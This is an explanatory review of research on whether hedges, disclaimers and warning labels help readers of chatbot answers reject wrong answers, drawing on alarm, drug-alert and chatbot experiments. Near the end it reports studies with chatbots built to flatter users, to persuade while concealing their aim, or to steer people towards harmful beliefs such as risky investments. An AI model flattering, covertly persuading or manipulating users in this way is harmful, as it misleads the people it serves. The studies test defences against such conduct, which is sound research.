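The standard adopted auditory icons in 2020. Edworthy, Talbot and Martin later had 83 volunteers identify three different alarms while doing a demanding memory task (*Responding to clinical alarms in unfolding simulated clinical scenarios*, 2025). Those who heard auditory icons identified an average of 10.5 to 10.9 alarms correctly, apparently out of 12, and took about 2.9 seconds to respond. Those who heard variants of the older tones identified 9.5 to 9.7 and took 3.4 to 3.8 seconds. The icons helped even with only three sounds to learn, but the volunteers took part online and had an average age of 20, so they didn't represent experienced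 nurses well. Edworthy also led the research behind the new sounds.

In these experiments, the old melodies were easy to hear in a quiet room, but clinicians had trouble working out which one they had heard. The results therefore apply more closely to hedges that resemble one another, such as the two uses of "may" described earlier, and offer little evidence about whether a hedge stands out from the text around it. A chatbot could instead write "this affects about one patient in ten" for a known side effect, and "I found no study of this combination" where evidence is lacking. Like an auditory icon, each phrase would then indicate what the problem was without the reader having to learn a code.

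Similar alarms that go off together can also mask each other, so a listener may not hear one of them. Text mostly avoids this problem because two hedges in neighbouring sentences stay on the screen, where an unsure reader can reread them.

### Grading alarms by likelihood

If an alarm must be sensitive, designers can vary it with the likelihood that something is wrong. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988), in *Likelihood Alarm Displays*, tested this on people who did a tracking task while judging whether a set of four numbers indicated a signal. The graded alarms could help people divide their attention and use the likelihood in their decisions, without necessarily adding to the demands on them.

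Wiczorek and colleagues compared alarms with different numbers of grades in a simulated chemical plant. Forty-four students did arithmetic while deciding whether to "repair" containers flagged by an automatic check. Of the 100 containers, 30 were faulty. All three versions of the check flagged 68 containers, using one, two or three colours. The students knew the PPV of each colour (the share of containers flagged in that colour that were faulty).

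| Version | Signal | Containers flagged | Share really faulty | Average number repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One alarm colour | Red | 68 | 43% | 38 |
| Two alarm colours | Red | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| | Yellow | 52 | 29% | 12 |
| Three alarm colours | Red | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| | Amber | 18 | 50% | 12 |
| | Yellow | 34 | 18% | 1 |

With a single colour, the students ignored 30 of the 68 alarms. They had no other information about the containers, so they could only guess which alarms to ignore. The expected result, calculated from the table, is about 22 unnecessary repairs and 13 flagged faults left unrepaired. With two colours the expected numbers are about 10 and 12, and with three, about 9 and 9. In their own analysis, Wiczorek and colleagues found that grading the alarms reliably reduced unnecessary repairs but not missed faults, which they regard as the more serious safety problem. With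 about 15 students per group, they could easily have overlooked a modest reduction in missed faults.

The third colour may not have helped as its designers intended. Students repaired nearly everything marked red or amber and almost nothing marked yellow, so they seem to have treated the three levels of alarm as a choice between acting and not acting. The researchers acknowledge that a single alarm with a stricter threshold might have worked just as well.

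Designers can also convey urgency through tone. In *Combating Cry Wolf*, Fallon (2004) found that people responded more appropriately to spoken alarms that sounded urgent, which partly offset the cry-wolf effect. An urgent tone would presumably lose much of its value if every alarm used it.

### Grading drug alerts by severity

Hospital prescribing software interrupts doctors when they order drugs that interact dangerously, and doctors dismiss most of these alerts, perhaps with good reason. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* (2022) reports that prescribers at one hospital overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts classed as very severe. When pharmacists reviewed overrides, they recommended a change in only 3.2% of cases. One pairing of blood-thinning drugs caused almost half of all the alerts.

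Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues (2009), in *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates*, compared two academic hospitals that used the same service to detect drug interactions. Only one presented alerts differently according to their severity. Over a year, doctors accepted 29% of 31,876 alerts at that hospital and 10% of 39,474 at the other. For the most severe alerts, the rates were 100% and 34%.

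The 100% rate shows that the software blocked the orders, not that doctors found the alerts more convincing. The slide *Tiered Inpatient DDI Acceptance Rates* states that the graded system imposed a "hard stop" on these orders, so doctors could not go ahead with the combination. A chatbot could do the equivalent only by withholding its answer.

Alerts of moderate severity allow a fairer comparison, because doctors could override them at both hospitals. They accepted 29% with grading and 10% without. Even this difference may not come from the grading itself. The slide suggests that doctors at the graded hospital were less tired of alerts because fewer alerts interrupted their work. The two hospitals also had different doctors and patients, and the researchers had no measurements from before grading began, so they couldn't rule out that doctors at the graded hospital had always accepted more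 alerts.

Later results from other places were less encouraging. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013) examined a three-level alert system in 36 primary care practices. The system's developers had already removed many unhelpful alerts, but doctors still overrode 60% of the middle-level alerts, which warned of likely serious injury. The researchers reviewed 496 overrides by the 62 prescribers who overrode alerts most often, and judged 32% inappropriate. In 121 of the appropriate overrides, the prescriber had promised to monitor the patient as recommended, but records showed monitoring in only 43 cases. Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week* describes another study in which clinicians were only slightly more likely to accept high-severity alerts than milder ones.

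Reducing the number of alerts doesn't seem to be enough either. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) describes what happened when a Baltimore hospital turned off all but its severe interaction alerts. Among orders that triggered a single alert, the number of interaction alerts fell from 19,217 to 4,461 over five months, but the acceptance rate rose only from 2.1% to 3.9%. Doctors accepted duplicate-drug alerts as often as before, at 7.7%, and allergy alerts slightly less often.

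Even the small rise may not be real. The earlier figure combined intermediate and severe alerts, and doctors may already have accepted 3.9% of the severe ones. The hospital changed only the number of alerts. When an order triggered several, they still appeared together in the same font and colour, whatever the kind of problem. The researchers thought acceptance would probably not reach the levels seen elsewhere unless the hospital also changed how alerts looked and worked.

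### What graded hedges would require

A chatbot could use stronger hedges for answers that are more likely to be wrong. Suppose the model that gets 1 answer in 100 wrong divides its 107 hedges into 10 strong ones, 5 of them on wrong answers, and 97 mild ones, 3 of them on wrong answers. A strongly hedged answer is then wrong half the time, and a mildly hedged one about 3% of the time. Someone who checks only the strongly hedged answers would look up 10 answers in 1,000 and catch half of the errors. They would miss the 3 errors behind mild hedges, much as the students missed faults behind yellow signals, and the 2 that had no hedge.

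Making strong hedges more prominent works only if they mark the less reliable answers. The plant's red alarms were right 88% of the time, and the students knew it. By contrast, most of the models that Liu and Cohan tested chose hedges with little consistent relation to their confidence. If a model used "I'm really not sure" and "probably" almost interchangeably, making one of them more prominent would help readers spot wrong answers no better than using one hedge for everything.

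## Do readers respond to hedges in a chatbot's answer?

In a few experiments, people reading a chatbot's answers trusted an answer less and relied on it less often when it opened with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but". These experiments are more direct evidence about chatbots than research on alarms and security warnings. It is less clear whether hedges helped readers reject wrong answers in particular, or whether hedges would still work after weeks of similar-looking text.

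### A search tool that hedges

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions that most people couldn't answer from memory. Participants could consult any source. One group of 114 worked without AI. The others saw a fictional search tool's answers, adapted from real answers by Microsoft's Copilot. The tool was right on four questions and wrong on four.

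A control group of 104 people saw these answers without hedges. Two other groups saw the same answers, but half of them opened with a hedge instead of "Yes" or "No". The hedges were phrases such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me" for the 92 people in the first-person group, and "It's not clear, but it seems like" for the 94 in the impersonal group. The rest of each answer was identical. The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so a hedge gave no information about whether the answer was wrong.

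| Measure | No AI | AI without hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer as the tool | 58.4% | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% |
| Correct answer | 74.2% | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% |
| Confidence in the tool's answers (1 to 5) | – | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 |
| Willingness to use the tool (1 to 5) | – | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 |

People who saw first-person hedges agreed with the tool 6.1 percentage points less often than the control group and answered correctly 8.9 points more often. The impersonal hedges had about half as much effect, which could be due to chance. People without AI did slightly better than any other group, but the tool was wrong half the time, so this result may not hold for more accurate chatbots.

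The group that saw "I'm not sure" and the group that saw "It's not clear" differed reliably in their willingness to use the tool, but not in agreement or accuracy. The results therefore don't establish that only the first-person wording works. Comparing hedged and plain answers within each group also gives a different pattern. The impersonal group agreed with 84.7% of plain answers and 70.9% of hedged ones, a reliable difference. In the first-person group the figures were 79.5% and 73.4%, a difference that could be chance.

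On the answers that included it, the impersonal hedge had, if anything, the larger effect. Its average effect looks smaller partly because people in that group agreed with unhedged answers slightly more often than the control group did. They may have taken a missing hedge as a sign that the answer was safe.

People's explanations for the hedges suggest why the wording might matter. In the first-person group, 20.7% attributed the hedges to the AI's own limitations, compared with 7.4% in the impersonal group. The impersonal group more often blamed conflicting sources or a hard question (51.5% against 41.3%). Thinking the AI is limited gives people a reason to doubt all its answers, rather than only its answer to a hard question. A few participants thought the hedges were there to avoid liability or to make the AI seem thoughtful, which gives them no reason to check anything.

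Hedges also affected how often people searched and how long they took. In the first-person group, people reported doing their own internet search for 34.1% of hedged answers and 23.0% of plain ones. The impersonal group spent an average of 2.23 minutes on questions with a hedged answer and 1.84 minutes on the others. *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering* (Sohn, Hong and Park, 2025) found a much larger rise in source checking, from 30% to 70%, but had only six participants.

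### The cost to correct answers

A hedge can also make people reject a correct answer. The medical questions had only two possible answers, so the accuracy figures show how often people accepted the tool's right and wrong answers.

| Group and type of answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Control group | 88.5% | 67.0% |
| First-person group, plain answers | 92.2% | 56.4% |
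| First-person group, hedged answers | 89.2% | 48.0% |
| Impersonal group, plain answers | 94.8% | 67.2% |
| Impersonal group, hedged answers | 83.1% | 52.0% |

The first-person hedge lowered readers' accuracy by 3.0 points when the tool was right and raised it by 8.4 points when the tool was wrong. The impersonal hedge lowered it by 11.7 points and raised it by 15.2. Both hedges raised accuracy on balance because half of the hedged answers were wrong. Kim and colleagues present this breakdown as exploratory, so the exact figures deserve less weight than the main results.

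With a more accurate chatbot the balance could tip the other way. Let *p* be the share of hedged answers that are wrong (the PPV of the previous section), *g* the gain on a wrong answer and *l* the loss on a right one. A hedge raises accuracy if *pg* is greater than (1 − *p*)*l*, which means that

*p* > *l* / (*l* + *g*).

This threshold is 26% for the first-person hedge and 43% for the impersonal one. In the earlier example of selective hedging, 47% of the hedged answers were wrong, so both hedges would raise accuracy, though the impersonal one would barely do so. If the same model hedged every answer, only 10% of the hedged answers would be wrong, and both hedges would lower accuracy.

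The calculation assumes that people would react the same way to a tool that was wrong less often. It also treats accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a right one as equally bad, which is false for the antifungal question. If accepting a wrong answer does ten times as much harm, the thresholds fall to about 3% and 7%.

First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the search tool. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) summarises an experiment by Xu and colleagues in which players of a word game were more satisfied with plain advice from a GPT model than with advice containing added hedges or expressions of certainty. In both experiments the hedges were unrelated to whether the answer was right, so people had little reason to appreciate them.

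### How a long explanation can outweigh a hedge

In the medical experiment, answers with and without a hedge were the same length. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, varied length as well as hedging. They showed 179 people 40 questions each, either academic multiple-choice questions or trivia, with answers from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 or a small version of GPT-4o, and asked them to estimate the chance that each answer was right.

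The answers opened with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", or a close variant, followed by a long explanation, a short one or none. Depending on the model, the median answer length was 64 to 115 words with a long explanation and 24 to 34 with a short one. Answers without an explanation had about nine words.

People's estimates rose with the confidence of the opening phrase, from lowest after "I am not sure" to highest after "I am sure". They also rose with the length of the explanation. The researchers measured the strength of the evidence with Bayes factors, which show how many times better the data fit an effect than no effect. The factor was over 100 for each step up in confidence and for a short explanation compared with none, and 25 for a long explanation compared with a short one.

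Long explanations didn't help people judge the answers. The probability that people gave a right answer a higher estimate than a wrong one was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, where guessing would give 0.5. Both figures are low partly because wrong answers were as likely as right ones to open with "I am sure".

A chatbot's answer can open with a hedge and end by stating the same claim confidently, so a reader who finishes it sees the confident version last. In one example, GPT-3.5 opened with "I am not completely sure" that two colliding carts would have the same velocity, went through the physics, and ended by stating that they "would indeed have the same velocity".

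Even without such a reversal, several supporting sentences can outweigh a hedge. Suppose a hedge halves the odds a reader gives to an answer being right, and each supporting sentence raises them by 30%. After three sentences, the odds are 0.5 × 1.3³, or about 1.1 times those for a bare answer with no hedge. This would be reasonable if the sentences were independent evidence, but a language model can produce three plausible sentences for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one. Steyvers and colleagues suspect that readers didn't weigh the content of the explanations closely and used length as a rough sign of quality.

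Fluency may work in much the same way. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) cites a study in which several people considered a chatbot more reliable than web search because its answers "sounded reasonable" or "made sense". Fluent text also makes it harder to find the doubtful part. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 12 people to highlight anything that seemed uncertain in long texts by a language model. Both very specific details and vague passages made them suspicious. On unfamiliar subjects, they often doubted the text as a whole but couldn't point to a particular claim. A single "I'm not sure" at the top of such a text would not help them find the doubtful claim.

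Steyvers and colleagues also estimated what informative hedges could achieve by keeping only the judgements in which the opening phrase happened to match the model's internal confidence. In this subset, people distinguished right from wrong answers better than another group had with the models' ordinary explanations, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. Most lacked the knowledge to improve on the model. Across these experiments, when people chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Kim's participants, who could look things up, did become more accurate, so hedges are most useful to people who can check the answer.

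### Becoming sceptical and telling right from wrong

People can accept fewer wrong answers because they have become suspicious of every answer, or because they have become better at spotting the wrong ones. Signal detection theory, a method for analysing this kind of judgement, separates the two. Let *H* be the share of right answers that a reader accepts and *F* the share of wrong answers. Then

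sensitivity: *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

caution: *c* = −(*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)) / 2

where *z* converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so that *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(84%) is about 1. A higher *d′* means that the reader distinguishes right from wrong answers better. A higher *c* means that the reader is more reluctant to accept any answer.

Here is what each change would do to a reader who sees 100 answers, 10 of them wrong.

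| Reader | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | *d′* | *c* | Right answers rejected, out of 90 | Wrong answers accepted, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any change | 93% | 69% | 1.0 | −1.0 | 6 | 7 |
| More sceptical | 69% | 31% | 1.0 | 0.0 | 28 | 3 |
| Better at discriminating | 93% | 31% | 2.0 | −0.5 | 6 | 3 |

An experiment that measured only overreliance would show the same improvement in the sceptical reader and the discriminating reader, even though the sceptical reader rejects 22 more right answers.

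In the first-person group of the medical experiment, *d′* was 1.26 for plain answers and 1.29 for hedged ones. Hedges made people more cautious about the hedged answers but no better at judging them. Because the hedges were placed at random, they could hardly have improved people's judgment. In the impersonal group, *d′* was 1.18 for plain answers and 0.91 for hedged ones.

The control group's *d′* was only 0.76, so people who saw some hedges may have judged even the answers without hedges more accurately than the control group did. Perhaps the hedges reminded them to check other answers too. These values are rough because they come from group averages and the control group's figures come from a separate statistical model.

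### An experiment with a polite chatbot

Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin (2024), in *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, used signal detection to study the effect of a chatbot's tone. They gave 196 students a quiz of 30 hard questions with four options each. 76 students worked alone, 68 had help from a chatbot with a neutral tone and 52 had help from a polite one. The chatbot gave the right answer to 21 questions and an invented answer to nine. For example, it might credit Hearst Castle in California to its real architect, Julia Morgan, or to a fictional immigrant called Giancarlo Fabbroni. The polite chatbot's answers included phrases such as "with respect". After each question, students learned whether they had answered correctly.

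The published results show a small benefit from politeness. Sensitivity, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, was 0.79 with the neutral chatbot and 0.80 with the polite one. Students with the polite chatbot were also more cautious and reported more mental effort. Quiz scores were 68% with the neutral chatbot and 69% with the polite one, compared with 39% for students working alone.

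The benefit may have been larger than these figures suggest. For the neutral chatbot, the paper gives acceptance rates of 64% for right answers and 25% for invented ones. If students had accepted 64% of the 21 right answers, they would have got about 13 questions right. To score 68%, they would also have needed to answer about seven of the other nine questions correctly despite the chatbot's invented answers, which is implausible for students who averaged 39% on their own.

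The rates make more sense as shares of all 30 questions. In that case, students with the neutral chatbot accepted 91% of right answers and 83% of invented ones, while those with the polite chatbot accepted 89% and 67%. That raises *d′* from about 0.40 to 0.77 and *c* from −1.17 to −0.82, so students with the polite chatbot were better at telling right answers from invented ones and more cautious about accepting answers.

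It's doubtful that politeness itself was responsible. A language model rewrote the neutral answers, and its polite version of the Fabbroni story ended with the claim that his role "warrants polite further inquiry". This sounds like a hedge, and the polite version of the true answer had nothing similar. If other rewritten answers differed in the same way, the wording gave students a clue to which ones were invented. The rewriting also produced some awkward sentences, which might have slowed readers down.

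Pak and colleagues also suggest that students may have examined the polite answers more closely because the tone was new to them. This would fit the idea that an unusual register attracts attention, but it would also mean that the benefit might disappear once people got used to the tone. The polite chatbot used the same tone for every answer, so the study didn't test what happens when one answer differs in tone from the rest.

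### The strong and weak forms

Readers do respond to hedges, which counts against the strong form of the hypothesis, that people don't notice hedges written in the same register as the rest of the answer. The best evidence comes from the impersonal hedge "It's not clear, but it seems like". People agreed with answers containing it about 14 points less often, even though it fits easily into the prose of a search result. People also responded strongly to hedges in the earlier experiment with the AI Marvin.

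In a study by Liu and Fox Tree, described in *Training LLMs to Recognize Hedges in Spontaneous Narratives* (2024), listeners were more likely to remember hedged details of a story than unhedged ones, but less likely to repeat them to someone else. The researchers thought the hedges had made listeners engage more closely with those details. A person told the story, however, and a chatbot's hedges may not have the same effect.

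All the experiments with chatbot answers put the hedge in the opening words, where readers could hardly miss it. None tested a lone "probably" in the middle of a sentence or a "may" in the fourth bullet point, so the strong form could still be true of hedges like these.

The participants were probably also more attentive than ordinary users. Kim and colleagues excluded 252 of 656 completed responses under their quality criteria, and they asked people after every question how confident they were in the tool's answer. Steyvers and colleagues made judging each answer the main task, and Pak's students rated the chatbot's expertise, the quality of its response and their trust in it before choosing an option. Questions like these keep people thinking about whether the AI is reliable. Someone who asks about ibuprofen while cooking dinner may not think about that.

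The weak form of the claim, that a hedge loses some of its effect when it looks like the surrounding text, remains largely untested. Most participants in the medical experiment's hedged groups saw about four hedges in 20 minutes, far too few to show how they would react to the two-hundredth. The researchers also did not vary how much the hedges stood out.

The experiment on length comes closest to varying this. "I am not sure" makes up nearly half of a nine-word answer but a tiny part of a 115-word one. If the weak form is right, the difference in readers' estimates between "I am not sure" and "I am sure" should shrink as the explanation grows. Steyvers and colleagues tested the effects of phrase and length separately, but their data are public, so anyone could check whether the phrase's effect depends on length. Even a clear result would be hard to interpret, because longer answers contain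 more arguments and sometimes repeat the hedge.

### Changing the surrounding text

Yazan and colleagues varied the style of whole answers. They gave 199 people six difficult multiple-choice questions, with an answer to each from either a neutral or a warm chatbot. The warm answers were the neutral ones rewritten with emojis, emotional words, the opening "Amazing question!" and a friendly offer to explore the topic further. Each person saw three right and three wrong answers, and could search the web or ask another chatbot.

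When the answer was wrong, the odds of agreeing with the warm chatbot were about twice those of agreeing with the neutral one (*p* = 0.030). Yazan and colleagues therefore conclude that warmth increases overreliance. But when the answer was right, warmth also raised the odds of agreement, by about 1.9 times, though this narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.057). Warmth seems to have made people more willing to agree whether the chatbot was right or wrong. It had no reliable effect on how often people found the right answer when the chatbot was wrong.

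The style of an answer can therefore influence whether people accept it, even when the facts are the same. A warm style might weaken a hedge's effect, or it might make "I'm not sure" more noticeable by contrast. This experiment didn't vary hedges, so it can't show which is true.

### Studies that last for weeks

No study lasting days or weeks appears to have tested hedges inside a chatbot's answers. The closest is *Safety Nudges*, in which 45 frequent users spent two weeks with a browser tool that flagged overconfidence, possible false claims and other problems. Nearly all said they had become more aware of the risks, but their behaviour didn't necessarily change discernibly. The tool's flags looked different from the chatbot's text, so the study doesn't show how people get used to hedges within that text.

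Longer studies of other features show that such an experiment is feasible. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a trial in which people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days under one of nine randomly assigned conditions. In *Tailored to you* (2026), people talked to a chatbot in five daily sessions and said after each one whether they would act on its advice.

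Reactions to a chatbot's style can change over time. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), 1,996 people rated chatbots over a month. A style meant to build a relationship with the user appealed to people at first but became less appealing with exposure, while ratings of helpfulness stayed stable. A one-session experiment would have overestimated how much people liked that style in the long run. One-session experiments on hedges might also overestimate how much attention people pay to them in the long run.

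### The missing experiment

A test of the weak form would combine hedges, contrast and time. Suppose participants use a chatbot for ten factual questions each weekday for four weeks, or 200 questions in all. The chatbot gets 20 of them wrong. At the rates in the earlier example of selective hedging, it hedges 16 of these wrong answers and 18 of the right ones. The researchers would assign people at random to four versions:

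- The chatbot always uses its usual layout and tone, without hedges.
- The chatbot uses its usual layout and tone, and the hedge appears in the normal run of the text.
- The hedge has the same wording, but the whole answer switches to a visibly different register, such as short plain sentences without headings or bullets.
- The chatbot hedges in the normal run of the text, and the register changes equally often but on randomly chosen answers.

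Comparing the second and third versions tests the weak form directly. If the weak form is right, people should check hedged answers more often when the register changes, and the difference may grow as they get used to the usual style. The random changes in the fourth version would show how much attention an answer attracts just by being unusual. Answers in all versions would need to be about the same length, since length itself affects trust.

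The researchers would record whether participants accepted each answer and whether they checked it elsewhere. They shouldn't ask for a confidence rating every time, because that would keep reminding participants to be careful. An occasional surprise question would test whether participants had noticed the last hedge. For safety, the wrong answers would have to be about harmless subjects, so the results might underestimate how carefully people read about their own medicines.

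Such a study would need many participants, because people differ so much in how often they check. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, 82 of the 199 participants visited ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none. With that much variation, the share of answers a person checks has a standard deviation (σ) of roughly 0.45. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference δ between two groups, the number of people needed in each is about

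*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ².

Detecting a difference of 10 percentage points would take about 320 people per group, or nearly 1,300 across four groups. The study could need fewer people if everyone first used the same version for a week, because the researchers could then measure how each person's checking changed.

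## Do warnings placed outside the answer work better?

If warnings fail because they look like the text around them, a banner above the chat or a coloured mark on a sentence should work better than a hedge inside the answer. In most experiments, though, standing disclaimers have changed people's decisions very little, even when prominent. Notices about a particular conversation or claim have had larger effects.

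### Standing disclaimers

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested the usual wording in a randomised trial. They gave 186 fourth-year medical students three case descriptions, each written to fit two possible diagnoses. The students chose one diagnosis, read feedback attributed to ChatGPT that argued for the other, and could then change their answer. One group also saw a prominent notice: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Students switched diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the notice and 15.3% without it.

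The students seldom took the advice even without the notice, so there was little reliance for it to reduce. In earlier research on advice, people typically moved about 30% of the way towards an adviser's opinion, while these students moved about 15%. The trial was also too small to rule out a sizeable effect. Its interval for the odds ratio, 0.46 to 2.59, is compatible with a switching rate of about 8% to 32% with the notice. Because each case fitted both diagnoses, the advice was never plainly wrong, so the trial measured willingness to take advice rather than overreliance.

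A disclaimer seemed to help in an experiment reported in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024). In it, 400 people answered two hard logic questions from the US law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They answered alone, read advice from GPT-4o that was randomly good or bad, and then answered again. For one group, the advice always ended with a reminder to verify it, because the chatbot might not know the full context. Two other groups saw different versions, described below.

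The table covers the logic questions on which the advice differed from a person's first answer. The last column is *d′*, the measure of how well people tell right answers from wrong ones, calculated here from the published rates.

| Version of the advice | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% | 0.26 |
| With disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 0.70 |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 0.36 |
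| Answer implied but not stated | 58% | 37% | 0.53 |

With the disclaimer, people followed wrong advice less often and right advice slightly more often. This is surprising because the disclaimer was the same whether the advice was right or wrong. It might have prompted people to reread the argument, which can expose a mistake on a logic question. They could not have checked a claim about an antifungal this way.

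The benefit could also be due to chance. The combined measure that Bo and colleagues used only just reached significance (*p* = 0.04) in a study that made many comparisons, and people's final scores didn't differ reliably between the versions. The benefit also disappeared in the bean task. If moving more than halfway towards the advice counts as following it, the disclaimer reduced how often people followed good advice from 80% to 74%, and bad advice from 61% to 53%, so *d′* barely changed, from 0.56 to 0.57. Bo and colleagues also expect that a fixed disclaimer may lose its effect over time.

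*The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) compared disclaimer positions in a survey of 52 people. They read short passages of advice with a disclaimer in a banner at the top, with one in small or bold type at the end, or with none, and rated how much the disclaimer had influenced them. The average rating was 3.40 out of 5 for bold type, 3.26 for the banner and 3.12 for no disclaimer. People gave similar ratings when there was no disclaimer, so the question can't have measured a disclaimer's influence. The differences between positions weren't significant either, so the survey provides little evidence about placement.

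### Labels that describe a chatbot's behaviour

"Can make mistakes" is vague, but a label could describe the mistake to expect. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested such labels for sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users and agree with them. In their experiment, 2,610 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat their behaviour as justified. Three of the four groups saw a banner above the chat throughout. The first group's banner said only that the chatbot was AI. The second group's added that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", and the third group's also mentioned harm to relationships and well-being.

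The plain AI label had no detectable effect. The two labels about sycophancy lowered trust in the chatbot's moral qualities by 0.18 and 0.16 standard deviations, and lowered its perceived objectivity by 0.11. But neither reliably changed how right people thought they had been, or how willing they were to apologise and make amends.

The paper's title overstates the contrast, because the changes in perception were tiny too. The most detailed label reduced people's belief that they were in the right by 0.09 standard deviations, close to the 0.11 for objectivity, though only one of the two results was statistically significant. The intervals for this belief also extended beyond 0.15, the smallest effect that Ibrahim and colleagues had decided in advance would matter. The labels may have had a small influence on people's view of themselves, but a large one is unlikely.

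People might have stopped looking at the banner. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) made their notices harder to ignore in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*. In the main study, people wrote a paragraph about their view on a political question, then edited an AI version of it until it reflected their opinion. Readers judged the AI versions about 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale. Most writers disliked the idea of this happening and rated its acceptability 35 out of 100.

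A follow-up with 669 writers added a pop-up that they had to acknowledge before editing the AI paragraph and again before choosing between the two versions. Some pop-ups described unwelcome effects, such as "AI tends to make your political opinion seem more extreme", some described welcome ones, and some described both. Without a pop-up, writers edited 23.1% of the AI paragraphs and preferred 57.8% of them to their own. None of the pop-ups reliably changed either figure.

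Röttger and colleagues conclude that ignorance of the distortion is unlikely to explain why people accept it, and that writers may knowingly accept it to get clearer prose. Writers may also have believed the general warning but seen no sign of the problem in the paragraph in front of them. An average shift of four or five points would be hard to spot in a single text, and the pop-up didn't identify any sentence that might have caused it.

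### From doubt to checking

Blanchard and colleagues distinguish scepticism, verification and reliance, which helps to locate these failures. Someone can distrust chatbots in general and still have no reason to doubt a particular claim. Sycophancy labels made people slightly more sceptical of the chatbot but barely changed how much they relied on what it told them. The review describes a similar result for misinformation written by AI, where an intervention lowered people's trust in AI as a source without reducing the influence of particular false claims.

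Correlational evidence also suggests that a notice that only lowers trust would make people reject some good answers along with the bad ones. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people who trusted the chatbot less found the right answer more often when the chatbot was wrong, but not when it was right. People who knew more about chatbots also did better when it was wrong.

Blanchard and colleagues further distinguish between trying to verify an answer and succeeding. A person might look up the antifungal, read a page about a different drug in the same family, and feel reassured. A warning can prompt the attempt, but its success depends on what the person finds and understands. The review concludes that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures it covers, and that cues that make checking easier, such as sources, work better.

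### Disclosing what this chatbot is doing

The clearest test of a notice's content comes from a study of political persuasion. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 UK adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. One group saw no notice. A second saw a card before the chat and a banner during it, both labelling the chatbot as AI. A third saw the same card with a passage quoting the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for, its method and an order to conceal its aim.

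| Notice | Average shift towards the policy, on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 |
| AI label | 13.1 |
| AI label plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 |

Of the people shown the AI label, 97.8% remembered it afterwards. But it gave them no new information, since 98% to 99% of people in every group, including the one without a label, knew they had been talking to an AI. The passage about the chatbot's aim, which appeared in the same place on the same card, halved the chatbot's influence.

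The added passage contained several pieces of information, so the experiment can't show which one mattered. It also doesn't show whether people became better at judging the arguments or, like the sceptical reader in the previous section, discounted true and false ones equally. Still, the card was very different from the sycophancy banners because it described the instructions given to the chatbot people were using, not something a chatbot "may" do.

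*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) tested warnings attached to individual replies. In the study, 488 people sought advice from a chatbot that was secretly steering them towards a harmful conclusion, such as making high-risk investments. After the third reply, one group saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative, followed by a short tutorial. From then on, a small tag under any manipulative reply named the kind of pressure used. Clicking the tag highlighted the manipulative phrase and explained how it might influence the reader.

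People without these warnings moved 15.3 points towards the harmful belief, and people with them moved 3.3 points, a reduction of 78%. No group saw the opening notice without the tags. The notice alone might account for a good part of the difference, since a single card had a large effect in the persuasion experiment. Because every participant talked to a manipulative chatbot, the experiment couldn't show whether the tags would also make people reject honest advice.

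### Highlighted words and sources

In the experiment by Bo and colleagues, one group saw words highlighted in red if GPT-4o had assigned them a probability below about 37%, and in pink if the probability was below about 61%. People in this group followed bad advice less often, but they also seemed to follow good advice less often, so *d′* rose only from 0.26 to 0.36. They rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful. Their confidence rose more after a wrong decision about whether to follow the advice than after a right one.

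The highlighting may have marked uncertainty about wording rather than about whether a claim was true. Even when nearly all of a model's probability goes to answers that call two drugs safe together, that probability can be divided among "fine", "safe" and "acceptable", so whichever word it writes turns red. A model can also produce a false claim in which every word is highly probable, so none of it is highlighted. Participants knew that red meant uncertain, but not that it referred to the choice of word, so the highlighting showed them where the uncertainty was but not what it was about.

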